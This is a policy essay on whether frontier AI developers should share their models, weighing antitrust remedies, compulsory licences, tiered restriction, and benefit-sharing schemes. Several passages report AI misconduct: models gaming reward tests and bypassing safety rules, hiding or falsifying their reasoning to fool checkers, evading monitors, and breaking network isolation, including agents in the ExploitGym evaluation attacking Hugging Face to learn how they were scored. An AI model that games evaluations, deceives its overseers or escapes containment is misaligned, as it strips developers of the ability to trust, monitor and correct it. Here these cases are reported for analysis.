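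An antitrust court would probably find that the cut-off did too little harm to justify intervening. Under the Brookings rule, the reason for the cut-off would matter more than the size of the harm. A regulator would have to decide whether OpenAI was protecting its contracts or punishing a competitor, and companies rarely admit to punishing competitors.

European law already covers the margin squeeze, a subtler tactic than refusing access. Suppose a dominant developer charges a rival coding tool $30 for the model use an average customer needs, and sells its own coding tool, with the same use included, for $20. If the rival matches that price, it loses money on the average customer even if it is just as efficient. The European Commission can treat this as an abuse without showing that the model is indispensable, though it must show that the developer dominates the market for models.

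Rules like these would stop a developer from using its position to take over one software market after another. They would also let more companies keep building on frontier models, which offers some protection against concentrated power. However, the rules apply only to models that a developer sells, so a developer could avoid them by not selling its models.

### Compulsory licences

A compulsory licence lets other people use protected technology without the owner's consent, usually for payment. The largest experiment with one involved AT&T. In 1949 the US government accused the company of shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market. They settled in January 1956 with a consent decree that required AT&T to license all its existing patents free of charge, including many unrelated to telephones.

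Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer studied the decree's effects in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation: Bell Labs and the 1956 Consent Decree* (2020). The decree covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of those in force in the United States. A later patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on, so the economists counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They compared this with citations to similar patents that the decree didn't affect, matched by age, technical field and number of citations before the lawsuit. In the first five years, citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17% relative to the comparison group. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

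Free licences to Bell's patents helped people in other industries but not in telecommunications. Bell still controlled the telephone network and made its own equipment, so a newcomer with a licence had few customers to sell to. Its monopoly over telephones lasted until the government broke the company up in 1984. If this carries over to AI, access to a leading developer's technology would produce many useful products in other industries but might do little to weaken the developer in its own field, so long as it kept its advantage in chips and customers.

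In a simpler case, India's patent office in March 2012 allowed Natco, an Indian manufacturer, to make Bayer's cancer drug sorafenib. Bayer charged about 280,000 rupees for a month's treatment, which very few Indian patients could afford. Natco had to charge no more than 8,800 rupees a month and pay Bayer 6% of its sales, which an appeal board later raised to 7%. The licence worked because Natco already knew how to make the drug and needed only permission.

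### Forcing out a secret

Patent law makes an inventor publish the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it. Anyone could already read Bell's patents before the 1956 decree, which removed only the legal barrier to using them. Weights and training methods are trade secrets, which the law protects only while the owner keeps them secret. Permission to use a model's weights is useless to a company that doesn't have the file. A compulsory licence for anything beyond hosted access must therefore include an order to hand over the licensed material.

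*Microsoft* is a partial precedent. The European Commission notes that an owner may have to write up information that did not previously exist in an accessible form. But Microsoft disclosed how its products communicated with each other and kept the source code. An AI developer that shared its weights would hand over the whole product, while sharing its methods would show a rival how to make the next one. Zapata Sevilla adds that intellectual property law may not clearly cover AI models, in which case a state could not simply reuse its rules for licensing patents.

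In the United States, the developer could also demand compensation. The Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given regulators its test data on pesticides, which they could then use or disclose for the benefit of other companies. The Court found that using or disclosing data Monsanto had submitted under a promise of confidentiality could be a taking. It found no taking of data submitted after the law had changed, because Monsanto knew the conditions and still chose to apply for permission to sell its pesticides.

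A legislature could use the same approach by announcing the duty in advance as a condition of a licence to train or sell frontier models, but this might not always work. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to let the government demand part of a farmer's raisin crop as a condition of selling raisins, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. The government would presumably argue that frontier models are more like pesticides. A developer that used its model only internally could reply that it had never asked for permission to sell anything.

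If compensation were due, it would be hard to calculate for an unreleased model. India could set Natco's royalty as a share of sales because the drug had a market price. An unreleased model has no such price, and compensation based on its training cost could be far below what its owner expects to gain from being the only one to have it.

### The length of a lawsuit

Sun Microsystems asked Microsoft for the technical information in 1998. The Commission ordered disclosure in 2004, and the court upheld the order in 2007. Enel X waited more than six years for the ruling on Android Auto, and the government's case against AT&T took seven. India's licence for sorafenib was quicker, but still took about eight months from Natco's application. Most estimates of how long developers keep their best models to themselves range from three to nine months.

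Authorities can act faster with temporary orders. In *IMS Health*, the Commission ordered the company to license its map in July 2001, about half a year after its rival complained. A judge suspended the order within months because of the harm it might do before the case was decided. The argument for suspending an order to share model weights would be even stronger, because a competitor's engineers would still know what they had learned from the weights after an appeals court cancelled the licence.

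In all these cases, the party seeking access knew what to ask for. Cursor, for example, can name the models it is losing and show how much it used them. A company whose competitor has a secret model may notice only that the competitor keeps improving unexpectedly fast. To file a plausible complaint, it would need evidence from inside the competitor, and by the time a court ruled on the model, the competitor would probably be using a better one.

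## The case for keeping the strongest models restricted

A model that can shut down a power grid becomes more dangerous when a second company can use it, unlike the railway bridges, telephone patents and right to make a cancer drug that governments and courts have made companies share. People who want to keep the strongest models restricted would rather accept some concentration of power than let such an ability spread.

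### When each new holder adds to the danger

Forethought's case for sharing relies on those who hold a capability keeping each other in check, but this does little to stop someone who wants to release a virus. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would release one if a model gave them competent help. A service with 300 million users would have about 30 such people, and the other users couldn't counteract them unless someone developed a treatment in time.

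In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this reasoning to national security. They would let a technology spread freely if it mainly helped defenders, and restrict it if it mainly helped attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They think AI often favours attackers in biology and against critical infrastructure. A new virus can spread while researchers are still working on a vaccine, and many old viruses still have no cure. In software, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, and power and water companies often leave even known flaws unfixed for years (patch lag). Some can't interrupt their service to install an update, and others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. Software that updates often, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend.

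Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, much as they do with enriched uranium. Officials would track advanced chips, developers would guard their weights, and hosted models would block dangerous requests. Countries would also agree never to publish the weights of a model as skilled as an expert virologist, because nobody could undo the release.

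Some advocates of restriction want AI companies to secure their models' weights well enough to stop both well-resourced terrorists and employees who might publish the weights out of conviction. They don't expect companies to keep the weights from a superpower's spies, because that could take years of extreme effort and would drive out the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

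They also oppose a single American project to build superintelligence, partly because China would probably try to disable it rather than accept permanent inferiority. They advise superpowers not to try to be the only state with capable AI. Their restrictions seem to allow sharing with an allied government or a legislature's oversight office, if the recipient could protect what it received.

### Access in tiers

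Toh and Jain propose three tiers, and regulators or safety institutes would assign each model to one. Models for learning would be small and open to everyone, with published weights. Models for research and business would require registration and identity checks, which would be stricter for more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and only for approved purposes. Every use would be recorded, and developers could not publish the weights.

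A model would be rated on its capability, how independently it acts, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest of these ratings would decide its tier. An AI teaching assistant that could run for days with authority over outside accounts might therefore count as a frontier model, even if its developer sold it only to schools.

Supporters of restriction oppose publishing frontier weights mainly because people can alter a model after it has been tested. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the model's safeguards, combine it with other models or connect it to new tools. The original test is weak evidence of how these altered versions behave, and nobody has to test them before use. If the weights stay private, the host can repeat its tests whenever it changes the model.

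Toh and Jain expect some weights to leak and some developers to publish theirs regardless, so they claim only that tiers would make spreading frontier models rarer and more expensive. They also concede that restricting access concentrates capability in fewer hands. They would reduce that concentration by making the middle tier broad and letting vetted researchers and auditors use frontier models.

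### The risk of theft

Each institution that holds a copy of the weights is another place they could be stolen from. If, purely for illustration, each holder had a 2% chance of having its copy stolen in any given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft among *n* holders would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is 2% for one holder, about 18% for ten and about 64% for fifty. To keep the total for ten holders at 2%, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.2%.

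In practice the thefts would not be independent. If all the holders used the same security software, one flaw could expose them together, so thefts would cluster and the chance of at least one in a given year would be lower than the formula gives. But holders differ in how well they protect their copies, and thieves look for the weakest. If a developer with a 2% risk gave a copy to a legislature's office with a 10% risk, the chance of at least one theft would rise to nearly 12%.

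The calculation applies to copies of the weights, not to hosted access. Fifty institutions can use a model on one company's servers without creating fifty copies to steal. A thief who takes over a customer's account can send requests until the host notices, and might distil some of the model's abilities, but he doesn't get the weights. Misuse is the risk that grows with the number of hosted users, and it depends on how many of them would attempt it and how often they would get past the safeguards. Theft is therefore a strong argument against handing out copies but a weak one against hosted access, which many sharing proposals would accept.

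### Evidence from cyber tests

The best independent evidence on hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

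A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had failed. Mythos Preview improved without the launch of a new model, so a developer's most dangerous capability can grow between public announcements.

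These networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no defenders on duty, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and each attack started from inside the network. The tests show that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 can attack small, badly defended networks, but they don't show whether the models could break into the network of a well-run bank.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyber security. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a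 hardened operating system to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user account.

These were OpenAI's own tests, and a company may benefit from a reputation for powerful models. But OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections, so the finding had drawbacks for the company too. Two days after announcing it, OpenAI released Astra widely with extra safeguards and limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers are supposed to catch much of the rest.

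Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records their point that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks. That makes Mythos Preview less exceptional, but both models could still be dangerous. The similarity is a better argument against relying on restriction for long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI sees hacking skill increasingly as a by-product of general progress in programming and independent work. Even if a developer restricts its own model, rivals may soon reach the same capability just by trying to build models that are better at programming.

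### Evidence from biology

The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Uplift is the help a model gives people beyond what their other tools provide. Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but judged that it fell short of the company's threshold for novel ones. The company was much less sure of this judgement than it had been for earlier models.

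A randomised trial with older models gave less cause for concern. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that researchers gave one group of novices access to language models and limited another to the internet. Over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the 153 participants attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from genetic material. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, those with AI did not complete significantly more of the work, although they made modestly more progress on intermediate steps.

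The trial does not rule out a real effect. Most people in both groups failed to complete the whole process, and *BioTIER* (2026), a study of which biology questions models refuse, notes that this reduced the trial's statistical power. If almost everyone fails, even useful help may not produce a detectable difference. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which predate Mythos 5 and Astra.

AI helped novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. The models gave no advantage on one virology task. The researchers suspect this was because every participant had received the main paper on the method, which suggests that much of the models' value on that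 task would have been in finding the right source.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's warning, which was about well-resourced groups. The laboratory trial tested beginners, who may fail because they can't handle the materials. A well-resourced group could hire people who can, so a model that mainly improves planning and analysis would help such a group more than it would help a beginner.

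Developers still have to decide whether to release models with little evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either an early version of Beam or the open-weight Kimi K3. Reflection used the comparison to estimate how much risk Beam would add. But the trial was very small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

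Supporters of restriction can reasonably argue that uncertainty favours waiting. A company that restricts a model can still open access if later trials find little danger, although this would delay some research. If it publishes the weights first and the trials go badly, it can't take the weights back.

### Models that may never be released

In *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in tests.

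Her sources described two problems. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to win the reward, which can include bypassing safety rules. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account that would satisfy the people checking it.

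Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option was for the companies to keep future frontier models internal and offer outsiders products for business, science or mathematics that used a model's abilities without giving general access to it.

Mills did not name her sources, so readers can't tell how many of them held each view or how widely their colleagues agreed. Some of the claims have support elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, though mainly in tests that told it to try. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) adds that OpenAI disclosed a pause in training and evaluating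 its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation. The site also notes that the reported debates were not a formal decision by either company to stop public releases.

### Internal use is not safe use

Anthropic stated the main objection to an internal-only policy in its reply to Axios: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example.

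OpenAI's models broke out while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. METR's investigation of the attack, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they should have been isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* describes the aim as cheating on the evaluation. METR thought the agents were trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

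The attack happened during an internal test and involved no thief or malicious customer. The test ran without the safeguards that OpenAI had on its public products at the time. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that those safeguards would have prevented the attack. If so, these models were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been in its products.

OpenAI then used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when it couldn't easily solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests that most resembled the original evaluation, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement in a simulation, but less than three weeks after OpenAI published the result, it had the isolation failure that led to its September pause.

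Developers already accept that some models need protection before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments to secure model weights in 11 of the 12 company policies it examined. OpenAI's policy requires the company to have safeguards in place while developing a model at the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release the model. But companies write most of these rules for themselves, and only eight of the 12 policies included conditions for halting development.

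An internal-only policy without limits on internal use would also create the exclusive control that supporters of sharing fear. Suppose a developer decided that a model was too dangerous for hospitals, universities and legislators, but kept using it to plan strategy and build better models. The policy would protect people from misuse by outsiders while giving the developer a capability that nobody else could check or match. Toh and Jain's tiers don't solve this by themselves, because they apply to users downstream of the developer, not to the developer's own staff.

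The non-proliferation argument is more convincing if it applies to developers too. One company is easier to watch than fifty, but someone still has to watch it. The developer's staff would need approved purposes and outside supervision, as customers would. If a model was too dangerous for any outsider to use, the company could be limited to studying its safety. The company would lose much of the model's commercial value under such a rule, so its willingness to accept the rule is probably the best test of whether it is restricting the model for safety or for profit.

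### Giving defenders a head start

Defenders-first access is a compromise between keeping a model internal and releasing it to everyone. The developer first gives the dangerous capability to people who can use it to protect important systems, then widens access. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos models to selected organisations that maintain critical software. OpenAI planned to let a small group test Astra's advanced cyber abilities before offering them to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

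Early access helps only if defenders can find flaws, write fixes and get them installed before attackers get a comparable model. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, defenders had about 16 weeks before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which could complete a similar simulated attack, though less reliably. That is plenty of time to patch a browser that updates itself, but very little for a water company that can't shut down its control system.

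Attackers can also use a cheap open-weight model to turn a fix into a working attack, as Epoch AI found with Firefox. Early access therefore protects people who update quickly but may increase the danger to those who don't. Developers could reduce this problem by working with software makers and users who are slow to update together, so that hospitals and power companies are ready to install a fix when it appears.

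Software makers should usually get access before individual companies, unless a company runs something as important as a power grid. When the maker of a widely used operating system fixes a flaw, it protects millions of customers who never had the model, whereas a bank that searches its own network for flaws mainly protects itself.

The delay hurts defenders outside the chosen group, as it hurt Hugging Face when closed models refused to help it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cyber security. These harms are easier to justify while attackers have no similar model. Once attackers can download an equally capable one, the restrictions mainly hold back people who obey the rules.

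A head start is less useful in biology. A model might help researchers design a vaccine, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to people. Companies that make DNA to order could use early access to screen better for dangerous sequences, though a determined group might find a supplier that doesn't screen. The case for waiting is therefore stronger in biology, even though the public evidence of danger is currently stronger for hacking.

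## Sharing the benefits instead of the capabilities

A developer that keeps a dangerous model to itself can still share its benefits, for example by giving away a vaccine the model helped design or paying out part of the money the model earns. Supporters of benefit sharing think most people need these benefits more than they need the model. A farmer can grow a better crop without controlling the system that bred it, and handing out the seeds doesn't give anyone the model's ability to hack a power station.

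Benefit sharing appeals to people who fear proliferation. But it leaves the developer in exclusive control of the model, so everyone else has to trust the developer to keep sharing the benefits.

### Money, products, services and computing power

Money is the most flexible benefit. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) points out that recipients may value it more than goods of the same cost, because they can spend it on things unrelated to AI.

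The products that developers can share include medicines and research results. In 2021 Google DeepMind and a European biology laboratory began publishing the protein structures that DeepMind's AlphaFold model had predicted, and the free database grew to more than 200 million structures. A biologist can look up a structure without running AlphaFold, and DeepMind can't take back files that people have downloaded. Medicines reach people more slowly because somebody has to test and manufacture them. A patent can also keep the price higher than patients can afford, as Bayer's did in India.

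A developer can also offer free or subsidised use of its safer models. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues put at a fifth or more of average income in the poorest countries. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, so even a free service would not reach them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international body that would acquire or build AI systems for groups the market neglects.

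Computing power is the least safe of these benefits, because a recipient could use it to train a dangerous model. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check what kind of work their donated chips are used for. They also warn that chips are of limited use without people who know how to use them. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were reported to have stayed there in 2022.

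### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the best-known plan for sharing the money from AI. AI companies would bind themselves in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The money would go to humanity broadly, and especially to people AI had harmed, such as workers who lost their jobs.

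The clause works like an income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit. The thresholds depend on gross world product, the total output of the world economy, so they rise as the economy grows. In the main example, a company earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Rate | Part of the $5 trillion in this slice | Amount owed |
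|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company owes $488.12 billion for the year, a little under 10% of its profit. Since no rate exceeds 50%, it always gains by earning more.

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that signing would have an expected cost of $649 million in present value for a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of ever earning this much. With equal yearly payments from 2060 and a 10% discount rate, their stated assumptions seem to give about $1 billion. Either figure is small for a large company. They argue that this makes the pledge lawful, because American courts judge a corporate gift by its expected cost when the company commits to it. They compare the pledge to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005,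 which looked reasonable then and eventually brought him over $5.3 billion.

A pledge that costs a company little at first can become very expensive to keep. OpenAI once had a similar rule, which capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about a quarter of them. That stake may turn out to be worth a great deal, but the company and its investors renegotiated the promise once it became an obstacle to them.

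O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about loopholes. If the company in their example split into five firms that each earned $1 trillion, each would owe only $7.32 billion, or $36.6 billion in all. To prevent this, the clause would have to treat firms under common control as one. A company could also owe nothing by spending all its income on chips and training. Because the clause depends on profit, it may take effect long after a developer has a decisive capability, or never if the developer uses its best model only internally.

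Governments could tax the profits instead, which O'Keefe and colleagues concede might be better. But a pledge to share them needs only the companies' consent, and it can send money abroad. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents such a pledge as a middle way, partly because ordinary taxes might not be enough if a few laboratories monopolised the gains.

### Public stakes in AI companies

In June 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robotics. Each would issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Large companies with other lines of business would first have to separate out their AI business.

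Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value on payments to citizens and on services such as health care and education. Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the first payment could exceed $1,000 a person. At $7 trillion, 5% is $350 billion a year, and the source of that cash is unclear. The bill would not require the fund to sell shares to make its payments, and fast-growing companies often pay small dividends or none. Sanders's office adds that the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but a fall in their value would still shrink the fund and the payments.

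The bill goes further than benefit sharing because the shares carry votes. The president would choose a seven-member commission from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commission would use the votes to elect directors, who could put workers' welfare and public safety ahead of profit. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block an ordinary shareholder decision but couldn't pass one alone. This would give the public some influence over a developer with a decisive model, but it wouldn't give anyone outside the company use of the model, and directors would still depend on staff to tell them what the model could do.

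Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had no official cosponsors. The general idea has wider support. Donald Trump has proposed that the government take equity in AI companies but has not given a percentage. OpenAI's policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), recommends a public wealth fund. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei has written that taxes on AI companies could pay for a universal basic income. Developers might understandably prefer proposals like these, at least in milder forms than Sanders's, to an order to share their models.

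### Sharing across borders

An American fund would pay Americans, although a model built in California could put people out of work in Manila. Dennis and colleagues describe three reasons for sharing AI's benefits with other countries. The first is to reduce poverty. The second is to help poorer countries build and regulate AI themselves instead of relying on foreign systems. The third is that governments with leading AI companies may want something in return, such as support for their export controls or new customers for their companies.

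These aims call for different benefits. Cash can reach the poorest people directly, but it does little to create a local AI industry. Chips and training could do more, but they also carry more risk of proliferation. Dennis and colleagues also count access to advanced models, even downloadable ones, as "benefit sharing", although such access gives recipients the capability itself.

Dennis and colleagues are fairly pessimistic about large transfers. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 did. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank authorised less than $8 million to help other countries buy American AI. Market forces may spread much of the benefit anyway, as prices fall and companies look for new customers. For now, they recommend paying for internet infrastructure and for narrow applications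 in fields like health and farming, which would be useful even if the larger schemes never happened.

Larger schemes would probably have to be bargains. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses offering AI resources and technology to countries that join a safety treaty. Members would have to restrict trade in AI products with non-members. Governments have made comparable bargains over nuclear technology and influenza vaccines, with mixed results.

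### Nuclear technology for restraint

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Under the resulting Atoms for Peace programme, the United States trained foreign scientists and supplied research reactors to dozens of countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made the exchange more explicit. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, while Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to help one another develop it.

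Some countries used civilian nuclear help to pursue weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. It had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq did, but after invading Kuwait in 1990 it began a crash programme to build a bomb from the fuel of its French and Soviet research reactors, fuel that inspectors had been checking for years. The Gulf War ended the attempt.

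Researchers disagree about how typical these cases are. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Miller thinks the technical help from such programmes is offset because they attract scrutiny and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions.

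The weapons risk from sharing nuclear technology came mostly from sharing equipment, fuel and knowledge. A country that receives electricity or medical isotopes can't make a bomb from them. For AI, donated chips are more like a reactor, while a medicine developed with AI or a hosted model that reads X-rays is more like the isotopes.

India's experience also shows the risk of depending on a supplier. In 1963, the United States agreed to supply fuel for a power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress banned nuclear exports to countries that didn't open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, and the shipments eventually stopped. India kept the station running because France took over the supply, but a country that relied on the only AI model of its kind would have no other supplier.

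### Influenza samples for vaccines

Vaccine makers need samples of new influenza viruses, which countries send to laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending its bird flu samples. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and it feared that Indonesians would not be able to afford the vaccine.

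The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011, after four years of negotiation. A large manufacturer that wants samples must sign a contract and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line or reserving that share at an affordable price. Manufacturers also contribute $28 million a year between them, most of which pays for laboratories, surveillance and other preparation.

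The annual payments have worked reasonably well. Nobody knows whether the vaccines would arrive, because the world hasn't had an influenza pandemic since the framework began, but earlier and later emergencies give reasons for doubt. In the 2009 pandemic, Australia had its manufacturer supply Australians before it exported to the United States. In 2021, the international scheme to supply poorer countries with COVID-19 vaccines was relying on an Indian manufacturer, and India restricted exports when its own epidemic worsened. A contract with a manufacturer doesn't bind the government that can block its exports. The American export control on Fable 5 affected customers of an AI service in much the same way.

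Indonesia could force a negotiation because it had something the manufacturers needed. Poorer countries have some leverage over AI developers, including their data, their markets and their help in enforcing export controls. That leverage will shrink if developers come to need these countries less, which is a good reason to make the bargain early.

### Depending on the giver

Dennis and colleagues warn that a broken promise to share benefits may leave a country worse off than no promise. A health ministry that expects a free diagnostic model might train fewer radiologists. If the developer or its government later threatens to withdraw the model, the ministry can't quickly replace it and may give in on an unrelated matter. Rich countries could also restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions.

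Recipients could ask for a binding contract. Within one country, a contract helps protect them if a company changes its mind, because a court can award damages or seize the company's assets. The protection is weaker across borders, where a poor country may have no court that can make a foreign government pay. A contract also gives no protection against a developer that can safely ignore court rulings.

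An endowment paid in advance is more secure, because a developer that has already put $50 billion into a fund can't stop next year's payment by changing its mind. If the fund held shares in the developer, they would grow with its success, so the payments would be largest when AI had disrupted the economy most, but their value would depend on courts enforcing the fund's claim on the company. Government bonds and farmland depend less on the developer, but a fund made up of them might be very small compared with an economy that AI had transformed.

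Even if a fund is secure, somebody still controls the payments. The Sanders bill cites Alaska's oil fund as a model and lists its yearly dividends, which fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's politicians set the amount, and residents can't demand more on the grounds that the fund is rich.

A third party could hold the assets instead, such as a trustee in another country, but the beneficiaries would then depend on the trustee. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves held abroad. They had strong reasons, but any country that kept its wealth abroad could see that it might lose access to it. Dividing the assets among trustees in several countries would make this less likely.

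If the developer became stronger than the state that was supposed to enforce these arrangements, the contract and the shares would fail at once. A foreign trustee could keep paying for as long as its own government could resist the developer. Recipients would keep what they already had, such as vaccinations, published research, trained doctors and power stations on their own soil, but they couldn't make the developer deliver anything more. Money and goods handed over early would therefore be the most secure benefits, and access to a hosted service would be the easiest to take away.

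### What the payments can prevent

Benefit sharing is most useful against poverty. A person who loses a job to AI can pay the rent with a dividend but not with a copy of the model. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect people who share in the gains to be less likely to support a drastic political reaction. This seems reasonable if the share is large enough to notice.

Sharing the benefits may also reduce the pressure to race. Suppose a trailing country has a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and trying costs it 10. Racing is worth 10 to it on average. It should accept an offer of 15 from the leader to stay out, provided it thinks the leader is at least two-thirds likely to pay. Sharing technology instead of money could have the opposite effect. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which a trailing country that receives technology gets close enough to the leader to think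 racing is worthwhile.

The calculation also assumes that the losing country only misses out on a prize. If it expects the winner to disable its army or dictate its laws, no plausible payment would make up for losing. Benefit sharing can't remove that fear, because the winner would still be the only one with the capability.

Payments also wouldn't stop a small group from using AI to take over a government, since the opposition lawyers and army engineers in Forethought's examples would need a comparable model rather than money. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a state funded by AI revenue to one funded by oil. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to listen to them, even if it still sends them money.

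A public stake could make a government more reluctant to restrain the companies. If every voter's annual payment rose and fell with the share price of a few developers, a politician who wanted to delay a dangerous model would have to justify smaller payments to voters. To counter this, the Sanders bill would let the fund's directors put safety before profit, but the directors would answer to commissioners chosen by politicians who depend on those voters' support.

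## Whether anyone can verify that the best model is the one shared

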